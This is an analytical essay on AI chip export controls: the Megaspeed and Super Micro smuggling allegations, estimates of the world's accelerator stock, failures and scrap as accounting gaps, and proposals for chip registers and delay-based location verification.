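A Taiwanese case shows the limits of checking a buyer instead of the goods. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade newspaper Digitimes, reports that Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 accelerator only to buyers on an approved list. Buyers had to sign an agreement not to re-export the servers or sell them to sanctioned parties. Representatives of both companies carried out an on-site inspection for orders of eight or more.

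Flying Tiger Tech, a server trader, got onto the approved list, then ordered 130 servers through a distributor and declared that it would install them in Taiwan for its own use. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people. They allege that 74 of the 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. These are allegations, like those against Liaw.

On paper, the controls were stricter than those for most commercial goods. But approval and a signed agreement depend on what a buyer says before delivery, and the servers left Taiwan afterwards. A later visit would have been cheap. With 74 of the 130 servers gone, an inspector who picked four at random from the delivery list and asked to see and test them would have had a 97 percent chance of picking at least one missing server.

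### What the Megaspeed investigation has established

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, buys accelerators and rents out their computing power. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years. The Chinese technology group Alibaba is among the companies that rent from Megaspeed, and Nvidia has said such rentals are permitted. The dispute is mainly about whether the hardware itself stayed outside China.

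In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what visitors had seen. *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings, puts the imports from 2023 to November 2025 at 136,000 accelerators or more, worth at least $4.6 billion, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of them, at least 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. If they saw 5,000, at least 63,000 must have been elsewhere.

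An Nvidia official said that staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the quantity in the warehouses made up the difference, and that number would have settled the question. The evidence made public by early December 2026 is a set of partial counts:

| Evidence | Quantity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
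| Customs records, 2023 to November 2025 | 136,000 accelerators or more | Where they went after arrival |
| Nvidia's visits to data centres | A few thousand Blackwells | Where the rest were |
| Nvidia's visits to warehouses | No figure released | Whether the stock matched the imports |
| US and Singaporean on-site check, June 2025 | No findings released | What the officials counted or tested |
| Megaspeed's own census | Announced in November 2026 | The result |

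The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline in November, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Singaporean police and agents from BIS, Commerce's export-control office, inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026.

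In November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the accelerators were "where they are supposed to be", but a month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. If that meant 98 percent of the 136,000, the remaining 2,720 accelerators would be enough for 340 servers.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told the US Senate's banking committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. He said Nvidia did so after inspecting Megaspeed's data centres, because Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia's general counsel made the decision and told Huang afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang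 says* (2026). Huang could not say whether Nvidia had passed its concerns on to the Commerce Department at the time.

The testimony seems at odds with the earlier assurance. Nvidia's staff met resistance over the boxes in or before June 2025, and five months later the company said publicly that everything was in place. Its staff may have opened the boxes in the meantime or accepted some other proof. Huang told the senators only that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and an inspector who has not opened the boxes cannot be much surer than that.

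Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and to investors (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied lying. The day before the hearing, Gioino (2026) wrote in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang's defence amounted to Nvidia not knowing. Huang accepts that smugglers have taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but has not said that any came from Megaspeed.

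Two later findings by Bloomberg have made Nvidia's position harder to defend, though neither completes the count. The first is that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average value in the customs records, about $34,000 per accelerator, that would be some 23,000 units, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. The imports do not prove that Nvidia broke its word, because most of its data-centre chips reach users through distributors, server makers and cloud companies (Tom's Hardware, *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*), and one of those sellers could have filled the orders. But a "no sell" list is a weak control if it does not bind them.

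The second finding concerns a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia hardware there and traced one rack, a GB300 NVL72 with 72 accelerators, to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. Gigabyte is investigating, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Because a rack, unlike powder, can be identified individually, someone who finds one in the wrong place can trace it to its maker, whose sales records should show the first customer. However, the rack's connection with a former Megaspeed executive does not prove that Megaspeed imported it.

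Nvidia is also a poor substitute for an independent inspector. It profits from the sales it checks, and its chief executive has admitted a personal relationship with Alice Huang but denied giving her confidential information. In August 2025, during the official investigation, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents in charge. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agents declined a meeting and that the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. House Democrats have asked for records of the episode, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The joint statement does not accuse Nvidia or any official of wrongdoing.

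Megaspeed rejects the allegations and says it cooperated with US inspections. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its accelerators, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have intensified their investigations and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers.

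A count by the buyer's lawyers would persuade outsiders only if it started from a list compiled by someone other than the buyer. Nvidia's partners know which serial numbers they shipped. An independent team could draw entries at random from their list and ask Megaspeed to produce each accelerator for testing. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a shortfall of 1,000 among 136,000, the team would need 407 checks, a few weeks' work in a dispute that has lasted since 2024. If Megaspeed could not produce an accelerator or refused to open a box, that entry would count as a defect.

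### Who inspects, and how often

The official inspection is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and are used for the declared purpose. BIS carries out these checks with a small number of officers stationed abroad. Each officer covers several countries and every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The checks need the host country's cooperation, as in Singapore, where local police took part.

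Both cases suggest that the visits come late. The check at Megaspeed was in June 2025, the year after Commerce opened its investigation. The inspection of Company-1 was in December 2025, about seven months after the alleged shipment of $510 million in servers. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Prosecution comes even later than the visits, and in chip-smuggling cases the goods have often left before anyone is charged. The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six such investigations under the Trump administration.

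The number of inspectors needed depends on the number of sites, but the testing itself would take few people. If 200 foreign warehouses and data centres held restricted accelerators, and inspectors tested 30 servers at each of them twice a year, at an hour per server, the testing would take 12,000 hours a year, or about seven people working full time. Travel, paperwork and negotiations over access could multiply that number several times, but the total would still be no more than a few dozen.

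For now, sellers do much of the inspecting. Nvidia has drawn up its own list of acceptable buyers and, at the White House's urging, sent staff to customers' data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Sellers are well placed to run a working test because they know their products and hold the serial numbers, but they lose a customer if the test fails. If the indictment is right, one of Super Micro's own founders arranged the purchases that its compliance team was checking.

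## The world's accelerators as a balance sheet: sales, failure, resale and scrap

Auditors at Megaspeed and Company-1 had to account for one buyer's purchases in each case. Finding chips that no buyer has declared would require balancing the whole world's stock, using the same equation as for a plutonium plant. PB would be the number of accelerators at the start of the period, X the number factories add, Y the number owners retire, and PE the number inspectors find at the end. No authority draws up such a balance, but estimates by the research group Epoch AI give rough values for every term except retirements.

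### Counting chips by the dollar

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

Chip companies seldom publish how many units they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales figures therefore estimates Nvidia's unit sales from the compute revenue in its financial reports ($102.3 billion in the year to January 2025). It divides that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its average price. The result depends heavily on the price. Sales of $10 billion correspond to 400,000 H100s at $25,000 each, but only 333,000 at $30,000. Although each chip has a serial number, outsiders have to infer the number of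 chips from revenue and price, much as the staff of a reprocessing plant infer the amount of plutonium from a volume and a concentration.

The result also has a measurement error. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 percent interval from 676,000 to 930,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, and the detectable loss at a reprocessing plant is also 3.29 standard deviations. An inspector with only this estimate could therefore miss a shortfall of up to about 254,000 chips, even after counting all the others.

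The quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The interval for the year is about 434,000 chips wide if the four quarters' errors are independent, and about 861,000 wide if one mistake, such as a wrong average price, affects all four. These are the best-documented chips. Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the estimate, and it has least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. It does not track the smaller designers.

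By the end of 2025 the five companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI puts the total three months earlier at about 16 million, which implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter, and reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held throughout 2026, the companies would sell about 29 million that year. This is plausible given the figures for individual makers. Nvidia is expected to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents that year and Huawei about 0.9 million, while Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

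### Who owns them

Epoch AI began publishing ownership estimates in April 2026. It puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. Its other publications allow a rough division of the rest.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest cloud and internet companies | 14.2 million | 71 percent |
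| Chinese companies, through legal purchases and domestic production | about 1.2 million | 6 percent |
| Holders in China of smuggled chips | about 0.7 million | 3 percent |
| xAI, the developer of the Grok models | about 0.7 million | 3 percent |
| Everyone else | about 3.2 million | 16 percent |

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the last row includes smaller companies that rent out AI chips, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware and national laboratories. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, and an undeclared owner would be easiest to overlook there.

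Even the 71 percent is inferred from revenue. Nvidia reports that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures divides that share among them using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each company spends on equipment. Evidence about a company's purchases can conflict widely. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta did not say whether it had met its plan, so the 116,000-chip difference remains unexplained.

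Bookkeeping mistakes also cause errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded that its researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The correction brought the ownership total back into line with the separate sales total.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell us where it is. When OpenAI or Anthropic rents chips, Epoch AI lists them under the cloud company, which may keep them in any of several countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, but customs records cannot show which building the chips are in.

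### Looking for the chips on the ground

The nearest thing to a physical inventory is a map of large data centres. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then count the cooling units outside each building. From the cooling capacity they estimate how much power the equipment inside can draw, and from the power they estimate the number of chips:

chips = power of the computing equipment / (power per chip × overhead)

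The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data-centre map uses a combined factor of 1.74 for servers that do not contain Nvidia chips. At that factor, a building with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI found that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the building could plausibly hold from 41,000 to 80,000 chips. Where a company has published its chip count, Epoch AI uses that instead.

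On 31 March 2026 the mapped sites held 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million in use worldwide, or about a quarter, according to Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*. By 3 December the share had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale, so the December figure corresponds to sales up to early September. With the extrapolated growth rate, the balance looks like this:

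| Term in the balance, 3 December 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Opening stock: sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Production: sold from January to early September 2026 | about 17 million |
| Retirements | Unknown; Epoch AI subtracts none |
| Book inventory | about 37 million, less retirements |
| Located in mapped data centres | about 17 million (11 to 29 million) |
| Not located | about 20 million |

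Nobody has tried to count every accelerator, so the last row is not MUF in the nuclear sense. Most of those 20 million H100-equivalents are probably in ordinary commercial buildings that Epoch AI has not mapped. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant share of the total.

The delay between sale and use creates another gap. At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes one quarter, but only 12 million if it takes two. In the second case, the other 4 million would have been in transit, at server factories or in unfinished data centres. A smuggler can therefore give the same explanation for a missing server as an honest buyer, that it is waiting for a building.

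### How fast accelerators fail

Epoch AI subtracts no retirements because the stock is young and growing so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. By its figures, Nvidia sold about 896,000 A100s, the model before the H100, in 2022 and 2023. Each counts as about a third of an H100, so they total 282,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all of them had gone to recyclers by the end of 2025, Epoch's world total would have been only 1.4 percent too high.

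Meta has published some of the best data on failures in a large cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Meta traced 148 of these to a faulty accelerator and another 72 to an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory. If each involved a different chip, the faulty accelerators alone would amount to 6 percent of the cluster a year, or 9 percent with the memory faults included.

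These are rates of interruption, and many of the chips probably returned to service after a restart or repair. The permanent failure rate must be lower, but it can't be calculated from the Llama 3 figures. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point of annual permanent failure removes 200,000, so a rate of 6 percent would remove a million more each year than a rate of 1 percent.

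Company accounts don't show how long accelerators last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own period to five and a half years. These periods determine how a company spreads a server's cost over time, but the company can keep using the server after its book value reaches zero, or sell it earlier.

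Accelerator retirements will grow. The roughly 29 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 exceed the whole world stock at the end of 2025. They will leave service in 2030 if accelerators last four years, or in 2032 if they last six. Inspectors will then have to judge write-offs of tens of millions of H100-equivalents without a reliable figure for normal wear.

Outsiders also track old chips the least. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's list of known clusters, includes 41,208 A100s, fewer than 5 percent of those sold in 2022 and 2023. It includes 460,904 H100-generation chips, about 13 percent of the 3.6 million Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024.

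### Repair shops and rebuilt boards

A failed accelerator may still be valuable. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia accelerators, mostly H100s and A100s that US rules barred from export there. One of them was repairing up to 500 a month.

The repair business gives a rough check on the smuggling estimates discussed below. If smugglers had brought some 466,000 accelerators into China by the end of 2025 and 6 percent a year needed repair, the shops would receive about 28,000 a year. A dozen firms could handle that by repairing fewer than 200 a month each, which fits the reported size of the trade. This is weak evidence, because the same firms can also repair accelerators that China imported legally.

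Workshops can also move a working processor to a different board. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that Chinese factories had stripped the processors from thousands of Nvidia gaming cards and mounted them on new boards for AI work. The same skill can turn two failed accelerators into a working one. Suppose module A has a burnt-out power circuit and a good die, and module B has a cracked die and a good board. Their owner truthfully records both as failed. A workshop then moves A's package to B's board and gets a working accelerator. An account based on module numbers would still show two losses, while one based on the IDs inside the dies would show that A's die is still working.

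Warranty returns cause a more ordinary version of this error. An owner sends a faulty module back, and the supplier repairs it and ships it to somebody else. If the first owner records it as scrapped, the world balance loses a working chip. The owner should record a transfer, and the supplier should confirm it.

### Scrap as a write-off

A plutonium plant's operator can bring MUF to any value by overstating measured discards, and an owner of accelerators can do the same by overstating scrap. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 H100s on its books and inspectors count 92,000. If the company says the other 8,000 failed during the year and went to a recycler, MUF is zero.

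In this example, only 2,000 chips failed and the company sold the other 6,000. The claim of 8 percent looks reasonable compared with Meta's interruption data, so the inspectors have no statistical grounds to object. Nuclear inspectors have an expected σMUF for each type of plant, but nobody has published a comparable standard for annual accelerator failures.

The 6,000 chips would be tempting to sell, because at $50,000 each they would bring in $300 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker who arranged an order of 2,400 chips at that price, for a total of $120 million, and another dealer who sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million when the manufacturer would have charged about $50 million. H100 prices may have fallen since these deals as newer models reached the market, but a working accelerator will be worth more than its scrap as long as anyone wants to run it.

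Existing destruction practice does little to close this gap. Companies shred storage drives because they hold customers' data, but an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so owners have less reason to destroy accelerators for privacy. Reuse is also cheaper and less wasteful. Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled 90.9 percent of its servers and components in 2024. A chip balance would need separate figures for reuse and recycling, because a reused accelerator stays in the stock and a recycled one leaves it.

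Keeping the dead chips would solve most of the problem, as it would with a foundry's rejects. If inspectors picked three of the 8,000 scrap entries at random and asked to see the dies, they would have a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of the 6,000 chips that the company had sold. The dies would be easy to store, since those of 8,000 H100s would cover only about 6.5 square metres.

### Smuggled chips

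Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because the manufacturer counted them as sold, but they are listed under the wrong owner. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved accelerators equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimates this number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted from legitimate channels. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI discounts these allegations because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected cases.

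That detection rate affects the result more than any other input. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without discounts, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators find 80 percent of the trade, and 2.8 million if they find 10 percent. With the discounts, this method's estimate is 530,000.

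The Megaspeed entry shows how uncertain some of the inputs are. Epoch AI lists 50,000 missing chips, the difference between the 136,000 that the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia's staff catalogued, according to Bloomberg. The 86,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the report that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells, since at least half of the imports were Blackwells. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China.

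The other method starts from the black market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

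The two results overlap, which is reassuring, but their agreement with other researchers' estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure into 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's market route also borrows much of its method from CNAS, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would affect all three estimates.

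There is little data to support such assumptions. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings, which implied that roughly 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise stock they don't own, and several sellers can advertise the same stock.

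Trade statistics offer a more independent check, similar to the IAEA's matching of shipments with receipts. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded server imports of $3.8 billion from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $400,000 per server, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 8,000 servers, or 64,000 accelerators. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment started. But it is large, and Megaspeed had many of its data centres in Malaysia.

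### A significant quantity of accelerators

To decide whether errors of this size matter, inspectors would need a threshold like the 8 kg used for plutonium. It could be the number of accelerators needed to train one model of concern within a given time.

Take a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that US rules used as a reporting threshold until 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. If the developer wants to finish in 90 days, the number of chips is:

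10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400) = 32,150

The developer would need about 32,000 H100s. Each assumption is open to argument, and the answer changes in proportion.

| Change to the example | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 32,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at the 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second that Epoch AI uses | 16,000 |
| A full year instead of 90 days | 7,900 |
| 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk | 3,200 |
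| 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for the model Grok 4 | 161,000 |

The same capacity takes up little room with newer hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records an expansion of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, that added about 101,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or 255,000 H100-equivalents, and 206 megawatts. At those ratios, 32,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the expansion, would be about 12,700 chips in some 176 racks, drawing 26 megawatts. That is well below 100 megawatts, the size under which Epoch AI's researchers expect to miss data centres.

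The gaps in the world balance are far larger than 32,000.

| Source of uncertainty | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's purchases in 2024: its own plan against Omdia's estimate | 116,000 | 4 |
| A100s sold in 2022 and 2023: all scrapped or all running | 282,000 | 9 |
| Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in 2024: width of the interval | 434,000 to 861,000 | 14 to 27 |
| A year's permanent failures: 1 percent or 6 percent of 20 million | 1 million | 31 |
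| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025: width of the interval | 1.3 million | 41 |
| Chips in use at the end of 2025: installation in one quarter or two | 4 million | 125 |
| Chips not located in December 2026 | 20 million | 625 |

At a plutonium plant the size of Rokkasho, the annual material balance can miss 33 significant quantities. The uncertainty in the estimate of Nvidia's 2024 sales is close to that for a single product line, and the uncertainty about the whole stock of accelerators is many times larger.

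The comparison understates how accurately chips could be counted. Even Rokkasho's operator cannot measure the plutonium much better than the instruments allow, whereas Nvidia knows how many H100s it sold and TSMC knows how many dies it made. If inspectors could see those records, the uncertainty about sales would almost vanish, and owners' inventories could replace estimates from cooling fans. The uncertainty about retirements would remain, and scrap would probably be the largest source of error in a well-run chip account. Counting it depends on what thousands of owners did with broken hardware and whether they reported it honestly.

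### Why the threshold moves

The IAEA has kept its plutonium threshold at 8 kg since the 1970s. A threshold for accelerators would go out of date within a year or two, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that gain at roughly sixfold a year. If it continued, the model that took 32,000 H100s to train would need about 5,400 after one year, 890 after two and 150 after three.

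Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If inspectors had set the significant quantity at 32,000 H100s, they would have ignored clusters large enough to produce some of the most capable models in the world.

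A threshold meant to catch only the largest developers would have to rise over time, because training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this problem in the European Union, where the threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations and researchers have recommended raising it to 10^26. The law allows updates but contains no formula for them.

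Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger inspectors are trying to prevent. If they are worried about a specific capability, such as skill at designing pathogens, the number of chips that matters falls every year. If they are worried that one country or company will pull ahead of the rest, the relevant measure is its share of the world stock. The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025, and would be a little over 1 percent at the end of 2026 if smugglers added nothing more.

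The relation between H100-equivalents and useful capacity also changes over time. The unit measures 8-bit operations, but how well a chip runs AI agents also depends on its memory and on fast links to other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two stocks with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore differ greatly in how many agents they support.

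Ageing helps inspectors, but more slowly than the fall in an accelerator's value suggests. The value falls because newer accelerators do the same work for less electricity, but an old one still runs as fast as when it was new, and better training methods make it more useful. Suppose a group hides 6,000 H100s, too few to train the model in the example within 90 days. A year later, 6 percent have failed for good, but the remaining 5,640 are enough because the sixfold gain from better methods has cut the requirement to 5,400. A group that hid 1.5 kg of plutonium would still need another 6.5 kg a year later. The comparison assumes that the group learns the new methods and can connect its chips well enough to use them together.

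If 6 percent of the working accelerators in a hidden stock fail each year, half will have failed after about 11 years, or after about seven years at 9 percent. After enough time, inspectors could reasonably close the entry for an accelerator that had been missing since 2022. They can't do that with plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,100 years. If any of the 59 kg of plutonium that Japan could not explain at Tokai does exist somewhere, more than 99.8 percent of its plutonium-239 remains, even in the part that dates from 1977, the plant's first year.

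## Proposals to register, locate and count accelerators

The world balance has wide gaps largely because accelerator owners have no general duty to report what they hold. Researchers and legislators have proposed a register of owners, electronic checks on where chips are, a treaty to gather chips into declared buildings, and audits that follow randomly chosen chips from factory to scrapyard. Each proposal has to deal with the millions of accelerators that companies have already sold.

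### A register of owners

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS, the US export-control office, keep a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. If sellers and buyers both reported each sale, as licensees do for sealed radioactive sources, the register would show the last known holder of every chip. A chip sold through a distributor and then a reseller would need several reports, and there are many small resellers around the world.

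BIS staff or accredited auditors would check the register, although no accreditation system exists yet. They could avoid visiting a data centre by drawing serial numbers at random and asking the registered owners to send in those chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would verify it and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime.

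Suppose the register lists 500,000 exported accelerators and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them. For a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip, the sampling formula gives:

n = 500,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5,000)) = 299.5

BIS would need to make 300 requests, which would add little to ordinary maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, the owners of 500,000 chips would replace about 2,250 a year anyway.

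The deadline may be too long. An H100 module fits in hand luggage, and the flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring back the requested module in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, but that would not stop a courier from flying the module to Singapore first. Embassy staff would also have to read the electronic chip ID inside the die, because a smuggler can move a label to another module.

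A register needs to show whether each chip is working, under repair, awaiting destruction or destroyed. The replacement rate would also help BIS judge whether reported write-offs are plausible. If an owner of 100,000 accelerators reported 8,000 as dead in one year, a rate of 0.45 percent would predict only 450. The rate is a weak basis for a standard, though, because it comes from one study of 1,056 chips. That is about five replacements a year, and chance alone could halve or double such a small number.

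BIS has only part of the starting list. Its licence applications and export filings show the quantities and buyers of past shipments, but not current stocks. Foreign data centres approved as Data Center Validated End Users must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For everyone else, the manufacturers' sales records would be the best place to start. Each holder would claim its chips, and BIS could ask the first customer about any serial number that nobody claimed. This would be a better start than the source register had in 2009, when regulators relied on holders' own reports. But an owner who bought smuggled chips would have a strong reason not to report them, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that all foreign governments would help to trace re-exports.

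### How a delay becomes a distance

A location check would show where a chip is without anyone visiting or moving it. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

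maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A cautious inspector would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because some specialised links come close to it.

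| Round-trip time to Singapore | Limit in ordinary fibre | Limit at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a poor connection. The time the chip takes to sign the number also increases the estimated distance, and 2 milliseconds of signing adds 200 km in ordinary fibre. The method is too imprecise near a border. To prove that a chip is within 100 km, assuming signals travel at the speed of light, the landmark would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds.

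Avellar and Grunewald write that a smuggler could slow the replies to obscure a chip's location, or use private high-speed cables to make it seem closer than it is. Such cables would mislead a check that compares replies with typical internet delays, but they cannot beat the limit in the third column. A relay in Singapore would not help either, because it would have to fetch the signature from the chip in Shenzhen, and the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. To get around the limit, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or take control of the landmark.

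Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the low-level software on the chip, would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the system for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which measures delays to Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes its fleet-management software as opt-in, so an honest owner can use it to help prove where its chips are, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

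Only chips that are switched on, connected and running the right firmware can reply. Older accelerators could gain this ability through an update if their owners installed it. A crated server can't reply, so the method cannot detect theft in transit or from a warehouse. A chip that doesn't reply may be in storage, under repair or smuggled to China, and BIS would know that a reply was missing only if a register listed the chip.

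### The Chip Security Act

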